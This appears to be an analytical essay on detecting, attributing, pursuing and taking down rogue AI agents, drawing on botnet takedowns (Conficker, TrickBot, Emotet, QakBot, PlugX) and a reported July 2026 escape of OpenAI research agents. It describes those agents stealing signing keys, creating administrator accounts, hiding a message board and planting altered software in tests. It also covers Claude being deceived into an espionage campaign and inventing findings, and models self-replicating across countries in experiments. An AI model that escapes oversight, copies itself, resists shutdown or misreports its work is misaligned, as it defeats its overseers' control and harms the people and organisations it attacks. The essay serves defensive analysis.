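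The companies might have made the comparison sooner. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July included no hostnames or account names. If Hugging Face had found OpenAI's hostname by then and published it, somebody at OpenAI might have recognised it. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details generally improves attribution because other investigators can add what they know, but they also report that the operators of one spying campaign dismantled it within an hour of its exposure. Exchanging lists privately would have had most of the benefit without warning the attacker, and ordinary software could compare the lists.

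### How much a second source is worth

A made-up calculation shows why the match mattered more than faster reading. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 5% chance that runaway agents from an AI laboratory carried out an attack. The other 95% covers other explanations, mostly criminals and spies who direct an AI themselves. The odds of runaway agents are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. As with the alarms in detection, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, here by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if runaway agents carried out the attack than if they didn't.

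Suppose the log contains thousands of actions performed at machine speed, and that this is three times as likely with runaway agents as with the alternatives. The odds rise to 3 to 19, and the probability is 3/22, or about 14%. Criminals are still a much more likely explanation, because many of them now use AI too. Suppose instead the investigator learns that credentials and a hostname from the attack match a laboratory's internal records, and that this is 500 times as likely if the laboratory's agents were responsible. The odds become 500 to 19, and the probability is 500/519, or about 96%.

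Even if the starting probability is 1%, the stronger evidence raises it to about 83%, while the weaker evidence raises it to only about 3%.

Many weak clues in an attacker's log usually don't add up to strong evidence, because the clues, like alarms, are rarely independent. Six independent clues, each with a ratio of three, would multiply the odds by 729, which is more than the match does. But speed, activity through the night and odd repetitions are all signs that an AI was at work. Once the investigator is sure of that, another sign of AI adds almost no evidence about whether a person was directing it. An AI agent might find all six clues in a minute, but it would still be limited to the evidence in the log.

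Strong evidence can also become weak if somebody might have forged it. If the match has a 50% chance of appearing when the laboratory's agents were responsible and a 0.1% chance otherwise, the ratio is 500. If there is a 5% chance that some other attacker would plant the same traces to frame the laboratory, the ratio falls to 10 and the probability that the laboratory's agents were responsible falls to about 34%. Investigators can guard against this by looking for records that the attacker could not have reached, such as a separate copy of the laboratory's logs, but they again need access to do so.

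### What depends on the answer

Attribution matters most when the right response to one attacker would be badly wrong for another. RAND designed its "Robot Insurgency" exercise around this difficulty. Smith and colleagues began running it in spring 2025, with about 50 players in all. The players included current and former government officials and analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run took two hours, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

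In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide, and that their motives are unknown.

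The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation in locking down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

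If the weaker evidence put the probability of a rogue AI at 14%, a president would take a great risk by treating the attack as the work of one, since other explanations would be six times as likely. The second source of evidence is valuable because it changes decisions like this. If it put the probability at 96%, preparing for war with China would be very hard to justify.

The players also found several measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Hugging Face took the same approach on a smaller scale when it cleaned up before it knew who the attacker was.

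The players wanted a way to analyse an AI quickly, trace its owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack, but were unsure what form it should take. Many noted that most AI experts work in private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. This suggests that a lack of access and expertise was at least as much of a problem as a lack of autonomy. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want than of how to get it, because the scenario supplied the correct attribution in the second turn, so nobody had to work it out.

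### A campaign with people in charge

A real case from the same year shows that a directed attack can look much like an undirected one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it calls GTG-1002 used the company's Claude AI models to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding against a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of data to take.

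In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude did nearly all the work, but people had chosen the victim and could have called the attack off. An investigator who saw only the victim's logs might conclude that hardly anybody was involved.

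Anthropic could see how the operators directed Claude because it ran the model. The operators persuaded Claude to take part partly by telling it that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Claude could therefore have answered honestly about whom it was working for and still been wrong. Anthropic's records were useful because they also included the operators' messages.

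Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report doesn't give the evidence for this. The report also acknowledges that Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude. Anthropic's records are good evidence that people directed the AI, but readers have to take the link to a government largely on trust. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep its sources secret.

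Anthropic's investigators also used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data from the campaign. During the attacks, Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. An attacker discovers that kind of mistake when a login fails, but a wrong attribution may be harder to notice, so somebody needs to check the conclusion before anyone acts on it.

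An attack's sophistication used to help investigators tell governments from amateurs, but AI has weakened this clue too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Anyone can download a framework that automates much of an attack, and the report describes criminals and a lone activist running campaigns that until recently would have needed many skilled people. Rid and Buchanan could narrow down the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, partly because very few governments could have built and tested it. That reasoning is weaker for an attack that a small group could carry out with AI.

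People who direct an AI still leave traces. Anthropic linked another heavily automated campaign to Russian espionage through one operator's language and online nickname, the group's methods, and its interest in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A rogue AI would have no operator to leave a nickname behind. But careful operators might not leave one either, so an investigator would still need the AI's instructions or equally direct evidence to tell the two cases apart.

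### Evidence that nobody will hand over

In July 2026, the necessary evidence belonged to two companies that were willing to talk to each other. But a rogue AI might run on machines rented under false names, or on the servers of a criminal group or a government that refuses to help. The best argument that attribution can require an AI agent is that investigators might then have to enter those systems secretly, find out what is running there, and copy the instructions or the model itself.

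To collect evidence secretly, an investigator has to find a way in, avoid discovery, and choose a new route if the first one closes. Rid and Buchanan mention a leader of the hacking group Anonymous who once logged into its chat system without hiding his internet address. The FBI had compromised the system, so the mistake identified him. Reading the address was easy, but someone first had to gain access to the chat system and keep it.

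A rogue AI could be a harder target than a group of hackers, because it might change how it communicates as quickly as the July agents did. A program listening inside a hostile system might also have to stay silent for long periods, because each message home could reveal it. If the program had to respond to a change within seconds without asking anyone for instructions, it would need to plan and act for itself, and to remember its purpose through interruptions. It would then have all three capacities of an AI agent.

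Stuxnet suggests that automation can sometimes do secret work without an agent. Its makers programmed it to check that it had reached the right target, which limited the damage elsewhere. But they knew the Iranian machines in unusual detail, down to the speeds at which the centrifuges would fail. Investigators could not write equally precise rules for a target that changes where it hides.

People have secretly collected evidence for decades with tools that automated only part of the work. They can plan the entry themselves and leave a simple program behind to copy messages. If the program loses contact or the target moves, they can try again. This approach would fail against a rogue AI only if the AI changed too quickly for the human team and every less secretive source had also failed. Those sources include the company that rents out the machines, the bank that handles the payments, and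 other victims who have seen the same accounts. A court order to a hosting company may take days, but it can produce records that an intruder would have to search for.

A government's refusal to help can be evidence about who is responsible. If a government knows that a rogue AI is running on its servers and protects it, the government bears some responsibility from then on, whoever built the model. Breaking into those servers could still reveal whether the government gave the orders, but other countries might reasonably treat the break-in as an attack. An AI agent that decided alone to break in would be making foreign policy for its own side, so people would have to authorise the operation even if the agent did the work inside the servers.

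## What does it take to pursue a rogue AI that keeps moving?

Pursuit is the hardest stage for a bounded tool because the target reacts. Detection and attribution work mostly from records, which don't change while somebody reads them. But if a defender closes one of a rogue AI's accounts, the AI may open another, move to a different machine or go quiet, and the defender's best next step depends on which it does. A programmer can write a tool that closes accounts, but can't specify in advance every step that should follow.

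A pursuer has four jobs. It keeps an inventory of what the target uses, such as running copies, accounts, stolen passwords and rented machines. It predicts where the target will go next. It gets access to that place, usually by asking the owner. And it decides when the search is complete.

Ordinary software can keep an inventory of the target's known locations, provided that sensors or people keep supplying it with sightings. Predicting where the target will go next may be trivial or hopeless, depending on how it chooses its moves. Getting access to the machines it runs on depends mostly on the law and the goodwill of their owners. It is hard to confirm that every copy is gone, because the evidence is a lack of sightings, and a hidden target produces much the same result.

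Two botnets show how people have done these jobs against opponents who fought back. In both cases the opponents were human criminals, who could plan but were slower than an AI would be.

### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. It infected millions of computers, which then waited for instructions. The fullest account of the pursuit is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm.

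The computers in a botnet need a way to find their controller. Defenders could have blocked a single fixed address, so Conficker's author had the worm use algorithmic domain generation. Each day, every infected computer ran a formula that turned the date into a list of 250 random-looking domain names (internet addresses like "example.com") and tried to contact them. The author could run the same formula, register one of the names, and leave new instructions there. Blocking that name would have gained the defenders a day at most, because the list changed daily.

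But the defenders could use the formula too. Researchers took the worm apart, recovered the formula and computed the lists for future dates, so they could register the names before the author did. Each name they registered closed a route. They pointed the names at servers called sinkholes, which added every infected computer that made contact to the inventory. Registering the names didn't let them take over the botnet, because the author had protected the instructions with encryption.

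Getting control of the names was harder than predicting them. At first the researchers bought them like any other customer. But two versions of the worm were soon circulating, each with its own daily list, and registering 500 names a day would have cost thousands of dollars a day for the foreseeable future (CircleID, 2009). In late 2008 the security company FireEye and its partners had tried something similar against another botnet, Srizbi, by registering the names it was about to use. They could afford this for only about two weeks, and then the criminals regained control.

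The researchers turned to the organisations that run the domain name system. ICANN, which coordinates the system worldwide, waived its fees. The companies responsible for endings such as .com and .org agreed to reserve the names, as did the Chinese authorities for .cn. The coalition grew from an e-mail list of nine people to more than 30 organisations, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009). It announced itself as the Conficker Working Group on 12 February 2009, by which time it had registered every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

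Four days later, researchers identified a version that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Conficker C, a major rewrite, followed, with a formula that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April. One member of the group recalls in SecurityWeek that 250 names a day had been "almost manageable manually". Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) counts 110 domain endings among the new names, while The Rendon Group gives 110 in some places and 116 in others. Most of the endings belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries, some of which had legal objections.

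Each infected computer tried 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so it had a 1% chance of trying any particular one. If the author had registered a single name, about 10,000 of every million infected computers would have found it that day. If the author had registered 100 names, about 63% of infected computers would have found at least one. If the defenders had blocked 99% of the list, 500 names would still have been open, five times as many as the author needed to reach most of the botnet in a day.

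The Rendon Group reports that the defenders blocked all the names on 1 April, but it also reports that a few countries considered the request illegal, so a few names may not have been blocked. Conficker's author didn't need the names, because computers running Conficker C could also pass updates directly to one another. About a week later, the author used this route to install a program that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software. Some of the defenders came to think that the 50,000 names had been a diversion to use up their time.

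The defenders had predicted one update route perfectly, but the author used another. Their work still mattered because the first two versions, which were on far more computers, couldn't update by that other route. Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the defenders had kept the author from regaining control of the botnet.

In the response to Conficker, software did the repetitive work of generating lists, registering domain names and counting infected computers. People analysed each new version, decided to recruit the registries, and negotiated with them. The only known failures to register a name came from mistakes in the repetitive work. Two names were missed on 10 and 17 March, largely because of human error in compiling the lists, and more computers upgraded to Conficker C. Better automation would have prevented this, and an AI agent's ability to plan would have added little.

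The group kept up the pursuit through its institutions, including its mailing lists, a shared store of data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the registries' daily routines. This was hard to sustain because many members did the work at night and at weekends on top of other jobs. By spring the registries were asking how long they would have to continue, and some national ones later stopped blocking Conficker C's names. The group had contained the botnet but had no plan for ending the pursuit. A year after the worm appeared, at least five million computers still carried the first two versions.

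### TrickBot

TrickBot was a botnet that criminals used to distribute ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In October 2020 Microsoft got a court order to disable the servers that controlled the botnet. The company wanted to prevent ransomware attacks around the US election on 3 November.

Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company had disabled 120 of 128 Trickbot servers, or 94%, as of 18 October. Microsoft initially identified 69 servers and disabled 62 of them. The other seven were everyday internet-connected devices that Trickbot's operators had infected and were using as servers. The operators then tried to add 59 replacements, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those.

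The operators chose the replacement servers, so nobody could compute them in advance and Microsoft had to watch for them. Finding them was probably easier because a new server is useless until infected computers communicate with it. Microsoft credits its Digital Crimes Unit, which had studied the botnet for years, and partners who monitored it around the clock. When a new server appeared, staff found the company hosting it, worked out the legal basis for acting, and had the server disabled. This could take less than three hours, and one host acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft. Microsoft also returned to court for further orders as the operators added servers.

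Microsoft's pursuit of the botnet became largely routine, even though the operators kept reacting. They mostly responded by setting up another server, and Microsoft already had a procedure for that. People did most of the difficult planning beforehand, when they mapped the botnet and prepared the legal case. Pursuers need a new plan only when the target reacts in a way the existing plan doesn't cover.

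Some of the operators' reactions fell outside the plan, such as trying to use a rival gang's network to deliver their malware. After the first seizure, Duo reports, they still controlled a few servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan, where a US court order would not have been enough.

The 94% figure is a share of the servers that Microsoft knew about, and Microsoft warned against relying on snapshots. Intel 471, a company that tracks cybercriminals, thought TrickBot was unlikely to shut down without successful action by law enforcement. It believed the operators could easily have rebuilt the botnet even if somebody had cleaned every infected computer. Microsoft aimed only to keep the operators busy until the election, and it saw signs that they were rebuilding instead of launching new attacks.

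Arresting TrickBot's operators could have ended it even with some servers still running, because the operators did the planning. Each running copy of a rogue AI might be able to plan and rebuild, so a pursuer couldn't leave a few running and rely on arrests. The pursuer's inventory of running copies would have to be much closer to complete than an inventory of TrickBot's servers.

### The staging account and the late checkpoint

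OpenAI had two advantages over these earlier pursuers in July 2026. It owned the machines its agents ran on, and it had records of what they had done. But the agents had used outside services, which OpenAI had to trace one at a time.

The most important was the leaked storage account that the agents used as a staging area for their attacks. They also used it to try to slip altered software into OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI arranged to preserve the public files before removing them. If it had just deleted them, it might have lost the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two investigations.

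The agents had also relayed requests to other services through the customer application on Modal, and Modal confirmed that its underlying platform was intact. Hugging Face found that the attacker's command channel moved between public services by itself. OpenAI could get answers by asking the service owners, but the trail would have been very difficult to follow if any of them had refused to help.

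The inventory also had to include things that weren't running, such as the leftover signing keys that let agents back into the package server on 19 July. The agents could use those keys to issue themselves new credentials at any time, so they didn't need to keep a program hidden on the server. A search for suspicious programs would have missed the keys.

OpenAI's search of its own network took longer than it first appeared. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the family of internal research models was shut down, and they had locked away the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) that it had since discovered from the same family.

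OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may explain why the first search missed it. It doesn't report that the checkpoint did anything harmful. Still, the company needed six more days to find a model on its own network, where it was free to search anywhere. Searching strangers' computers for a model that was trying to hide would be much harder.

The list of affected outsiders grew for months as OpenAI reviewed other agent activity. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report, based on the work of six independent investigators, that the agents had also left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry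 site. OpenAI said it was reviewing the most serious cases first, so it may already have known about some of these sites. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) later reported two cases that OpenAI rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed for months.

### Knowing when to stop

A pursuer can estimate how many copies of a rogue AI it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate wild animal populations. Suppose one team finds 40 copies, a second team finds 30, and 24 copies appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If its 30 copies are also 60% of the total, there are 50 copies. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are still missing.

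The estimate works only if the searches are independent and every copy is about equally easy to find. If both teams look for heavy network traffic, both will find the busy copies and miss the quiet ones. Their lists will overlap almost completely, and the estimate will wrongly imply that nothing is left. This gets worse when the target reacts, because the copies that survive each round tend to be the ones the pursuer's methods are bad at finding.

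Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for rogue behaviour by its own models. ITPro reports that the company scanned 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. To work quickly, it used an "agentic search", which missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

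This is slight evidence that a pursuer can be thorough without an agent. People couldn't have read 141,000 transcripts, so software had to do it. But the search failed because it left out some of the records, and Anthropic discovered the omission only when somebody went through the records for another purpose. A bounded tool that checked the list of transcripts against a full list of test runs might have caught it sooner.

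Seeing no activity is also weak evidence that no copies remain, if copies can wait. Suppose each remaining copy does something visible once every 30 days on average, at random times. A given copy then has about a 37% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days and about a 5% chance of going unnoticed for 90. Somebody has to decide how long to keep looking and how much risk to accept. That decision depends on what a single missed copy could do, especially whether it could make more copies.

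### Copies on other people's machines

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that once an agent leaves the machines it started on and begins to copy itself, the defender has to disable every copy to stop it.

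Earlier evaluations tested parts of this ability. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had already given it access to the destination. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues from the same year, covers obtaining resources, taking model weights, installing them elsewhere and staying in place. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in more than half of cases when given ten tries at each task. RepliBench scores these skills separately, so it doesn't show that a model could combine them.

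Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process by instructing models to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. It is an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs large AI models). Also excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. Those two installed a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Models from mid-2025 did much worse. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 runs and GPT-5 in none of 47.

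In another test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a server in the United States, from there to one in Finland, and from there to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. Microsoft's staff could get TrickBot servers disabled in about that time, but only after years of preparation. Anyone pursuing these copies would have needed help in four countries.

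Spreading was easier in the experiment than it would be in a real escape. Each server had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and the researchers told the model where to find the next server. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The results show that a model can spread, but nobody was chasing the copies, so the experiment didn't test whether they would survive a pursuit.

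The researchers had also told these models to replicate, so the results don't show whether models would try it unprompted. The success rate in the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but Air and colleagues report that the institute saw no model attempt replication spontaneously. When Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a group of servers and put them under operational pressure, however, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves.

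The most useful finding for a pursuer is that the copies need GPUs. A copy of a large model can't hide on an ordinary office computer. It needs an expensive machine, has to move a lot of data there (about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model in the experiment), and then uses a lot of computing power, all of which leaves traces. But AI companies also move large models and run them all day, so the same traces may come from legitimate work. The copies in the experiment also differed in how the agents had set them up, so no single fingerprint would have identified them all. Air and colleagues expect the number of possible hiding places to grow as capable models get smaller and GPUs become more common.

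### Does a reacting target need a planning AI?

The argument for a planning AI is that each move by the defender changes what the target does next, so any fixed plan soon goes out of date. The defender needs something that can replan throughout the pursuit. If the target is an AI, the argument goes, only another AI can do this.

Plans go out of date. Conficker's author had a way around the blocked names within two months of the Working Group's announcement. But people can make the new plan, as they did in the Conficker, TrickBot and OpenAI cases, where they held the goal and used tools to search and to repeat steps. If the target gives a defender time to think, the defender can have a program examine the options and then choose one, as some postal chess players do.

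One difficulty is the number of places a rogue AI could go. Defenders could compute all 50,000 names on Conficker's list, but an AI that chooses its own moves has no formula for them to recover. Suppose it has ten plausible places to go at each move. A pursuer that finds it again after every move has to search ten places each time. If the pursuer misses two consecutive moves, the AI could be in any of 100 places, and after four, any of 10,000, assuming no overlap.

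No team could rank 10,000 possible places by hand, and a fixed rule would do badly if the target learned it. A language model could rank them and revise the ranking as new evidence arrived. It would not be an AI agent as long as people decided which places to approach, just as a threat hunter with read-only access is not one.

Branches multiply mainly because the pursuer loses contact, so keeping contact may help more than better prediction. Computers infected with Conficker called in every day, and the sinkholes recorded them. A copied AI might not contact any outside server, since the copies in Air and colleagues' experiment could run without outside help once the transfer was complete. But a copy that does nothing visible isn't achieving much in the outside world, and the pursuer can leave sensors and decoys in place and wait for it to act. Waiting takes a lot of persistence and very little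 planning. An institution can supply that persistence if somebody keeps paying for it, but nobody did for Srizbi.

The reply is weakest when there is no cooperative owner to ask. Every successful step in these pursuits depended on someone who controlled the next place and was willing, or legally obliged, to help. Without such a person, a model that only gives advice can't solve the problem, because the pursuer already knows where to go but can't get in.

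Even so, a defender can ask people other than the machine's owner for help. Most owners of computers with Conficker had no idea they were part of a botnet. The Working Group blocked the domain names through the registries that all those computers relied on, so it didn't need the owners' permission. A pursuer of a rogue AI could go to the company that hosts a machine, connects it to the internet or processes the payments for it. At present this should work fairly well for large models, because many of the machines that can run them are in commercial data centres. It will work less well if capable models can run on computers in people's homes.

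That leaves places where everyone with control refuses to help, such as a data centre under a hostile government's protection. To follow the target inside, a pursuer has to break in. As with collecting evidence secretly, this requires an AI agent only if the target moves too fast for a human team or the team can't stay in contact with its tools. The pursuer could instead ask other networks to refuse all traffic from the data centre. This would limit what the AI could do outside, but would leave the copy running and cut off everyone else who used the same machines.

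## Can a takedown be carried out by a tool following a human plan?

A bounded tool can carry out most of a takedown once people have planned it, and police forces have removed malware from many thousands of computers this way. A takedown has four steps. First, the defender identifies every part of the target that could restore the others. Second, it obtains the authority to act, usually on machines that belong to other people. Third, it acts on all the parts at once, or close enough together that the target can't use one to rebuild another. Fourth, it checks whether the target has come back.

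Mapping and authority depend heavily on judgement. Software can list the servers that a botnet's computers contact, but somebody has to decide when the list is complete enough to act on. Waiting gives the botnet time to do more harm, but acting too early warns the operators and leaves them a spare server. Checking for a return is partly routine, because a sensor can watch for familiar traffic, but somebody has to recognise a target that comes back in another form.

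Acting against every target at the same time is mostly a matter of carrying out a plan, and it matters more when the target copies itself. Suppose eight copies of a rogue AI are running and each makes another copy every hour, roughly the pace at which a model moved between servers in Palisade Research's experiment. If the defender removes two copies at the end of each hour, 14 are left after the first hour, 26 after the second and 50 after the third. If the defender removes all eight in the same minute, none are left. This requires getting eight permissions and testing eight commands beforehand, but a timer can then run the commands.

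### Emotet

Emotet was malware whose operators broke into computers and sold the access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes several hundred servers around the world that variously managed infected computers, spread the malware to new ones, served criminal customers or made the network harder to take down. Authorities from eight countries planned the operation, and Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated it. In January 2021 the authorities took control of the servers and redirected infected computers to servers run by the police.

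The police used Emotet's own update system to reach infected computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators identified the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file of their own. Infected computers then downloaded the file as a routine update, which cut them off from Emotet's operators.

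The same file contained a timed uninstaller. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed it for the security company Malwarebytes, found that it compared the computer's date with a fixed deadline. It behaved much like ordinary Emotet until the deadline, except that it reported to a police server, and then removed itself. The deadline was 25 April. The first published analysis gave it as 25 March because the code counted months from zero.

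SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes Malwarebytes' description of the removal routine as "very simple". The routine deleted the Windows service that ran Emotet and the setting that started it automatically. It then tried to move the Emotet file to a temporary folder, failed, and stopped. The failed move probably did little harm, since nothing was left to start the file again. The program did no planning, and its only check was whether the date had passed.

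People made the harder decision, to leave the disarmed malware in place for three months. Germany's Federal Criminal Police, who led the uninstallation, wanted to identify the affected systems, gather evidence, and give owners the chance to clean their computers fully. Owners needed this chance because the police file didn't remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. A defender that deleted every copy as soon as possible would have destroyed evidence and left some owners unaware that they still had other malware.

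The published figures can't be turned into a success rate. The German police counted more than 50,000 systems redirected to their servers, while SecurityWeek reported that roughly one million computers were removing Emotet. The Justice Department's count of 1.6 million infections covers more than nine months, and many of them had presumably ended before the police acted. The takedown also wasn't permanent, because in November 2021 somebody began rebuilding Emotet through computers already infected with TrickBot.

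### QakBot

The FBI led a similar operation against QakBot, another botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into victims' networks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (August 2023) says the FBI gained access to the botnet's infrastructure and identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to be infected, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent infected computers an instruction to download an uninstaller. Krebs on Security (2023) put the number of computers cleaned in the tens of thousands.

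The uninstaller separated each infected computer from the botnet so that nobody could use QakBot to install anything else on it. It didn't remove other malware, and the Justice Department says the operation didn't read or change the owners' information. Authorities in six other countries took part, and the FBI's director described the operation as "sequenced". The Justice Department also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency from the QakBot group.

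The botnet was back three months later, according to Jessica Lyons of The Register. In May 2025 prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, whom they accuse of leading the group. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) alleges in its court filing that the conspirators kept breaking into companies by other means, including spam bombing, in which they flooded employees' inboxes with unwanted e-mail and then tricked them.

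The uninstaller removed the QakBot malware it was designed to remove, but the people who could write new malware or find another way in were still free. QakBot's return therefore doesn't show that the uninstaller needed to be more capable. TrickBot's operators also rebuilt while Microsoft was still seizing servers. A more capable removal program on the victims' computers would have had no effect on the operators.

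### PlugX

The PlugX malware shows that much of the difficulty of a takedown can lie in getting permission. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used one version to steal information, and that version also spread through USB drives. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that had controlled the infected computers in September 2023. Sekoia researchers Aime and Meslay took over the server's internet address for $7, as they describe in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024). Within six months, computers at about 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries had contacted it, though only 90,000 to 100,000 addresses appeared on any one day. Aime and Meslay warned that someone else could take over a seemingly dead botnet and reuse it.

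This version of PlugX contained a command to delete itself. Sekoia worked out how to send it and designed a removal program that would also clean any infected USB drive connected at the time. As SecurityWeek explains, neither the command nor the program was guaranteed to eradicate the worm, because the removal program would not stay on the computer. An infected drive that was not connected at the time could bring PlugX back. A program that stayed and checked every new drive would have been more thorough but harder to justify, because it would have been uninvited software running indefinitely on strangers' computers.

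Sekoia could have sent the command to every computer that connected to its server. But its researchers worried about the legal problems, The Record reports, and left the decision to each country's authorities. In a week, the company built a website where officials could log in, see the infections in their country, and choose which networks to clean. When a computer on one of those networks connected, Sekoia's server sent it a small removal program and recorded that it had done so.

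Fewer than 6% of the affected countries used the tool, although it was free and the technical work was finished. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of their infections, 22 expressed interest in removing them, and 10 went ahead. The server sent 59,475 removal programs to 5,539 addresses. An AI agent could perhaps have written the software in less than a week, but governments would still have had to consent to its use.

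The United States ran its part of the operation under nine court warrants, the first obtained in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (January 2025) credits French police and Sekoia with leading the international effort. The commands made PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and delete itself. Before the Justice Department obtained the warrants, the FBI tested the commands to confirm that they worked, didn't interfere with the computers' legitimate functions, and didn't collect the contents of files. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

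Infected USB drives could bring the malware back after that. The Justice Department advised people to use antivirus software to prevent reinfection and said the FBI was still investigating the hackers.

### Permission to alter a stranger's computer

These operations changed computers whose owners mostly didn't know they had a problem. An FBI affidavit in the Emotet case states that foreign police, not FBI agents, replaced the file on a server overseas. The replacement still reached computers in the United States, and Hasherezade and Segura call pushing code through a botnet legally "thorny". In April 2021 the FBI acted more directly, deleting hundreds of web shells (hidden programs that let an intruder back in) from e-mail servers without their owners' consent.

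The authorities limited what their code could affect. In the Emotet and QakBot operations, it could affect only what the criminals had installed, even when other malware left a computer unsafe. Testing can show that a short program stays within such a limit, because the program does the same thing on every machine. In the PlugX operation, the authorities also notified the computers' owners through their internet providers.

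An AI agent would be harder to authorise in this way, because a judge can't review its steps in advance if the agent chooses them after it arrives. The judge could instead approve limits, such as which machines the agent may enter, what it may delete and when it must stop. But the limits would have to cover situations nobody has foreseen, and someone would have to show that the agent will keep to them.

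A rogue AI could also make it harder to tell what it had installed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got the company's package server to store altered software under the name of a trusted program. OpenAI found no evidence that any other task ran the altered software. A removal tool that identified files by name would have left it in place, and one that deleted anything suspicious might have deleted the genuine program elsewhere. The owner can compare the file with the original, but a court or an outside defender might not know to do so.

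### OpenAI cleans its own machines

OpenAI could clean its own research network without a warrant or an outsider's consent. It reports that in the first hours of 20 July 2026, responders terminated six pods (groups of programs that run together) that its agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, that the agents had used for their message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made. At 00:55 UTC, responders deleted one such account, possibly one of the 22, that had existed for about eight hours.

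A script could have carried out all of the takedown except deciding which accounts belonged to the agents and which to staff or ordinary software. That decision required judgement, because deleting the wrong account could have stopped legitimate work.

These removals alone would not have been enough while the stolen signing keys still worked, so OpenAI also blocked the hacking evaluation from running, initially denied all outbound network access to tasks in the research environment, and eventually removed the package server from that environment. It began rebuilding the compromised cluster of machines, along with the cluster's database and storage, so it didn't have to find every change the agents had made.

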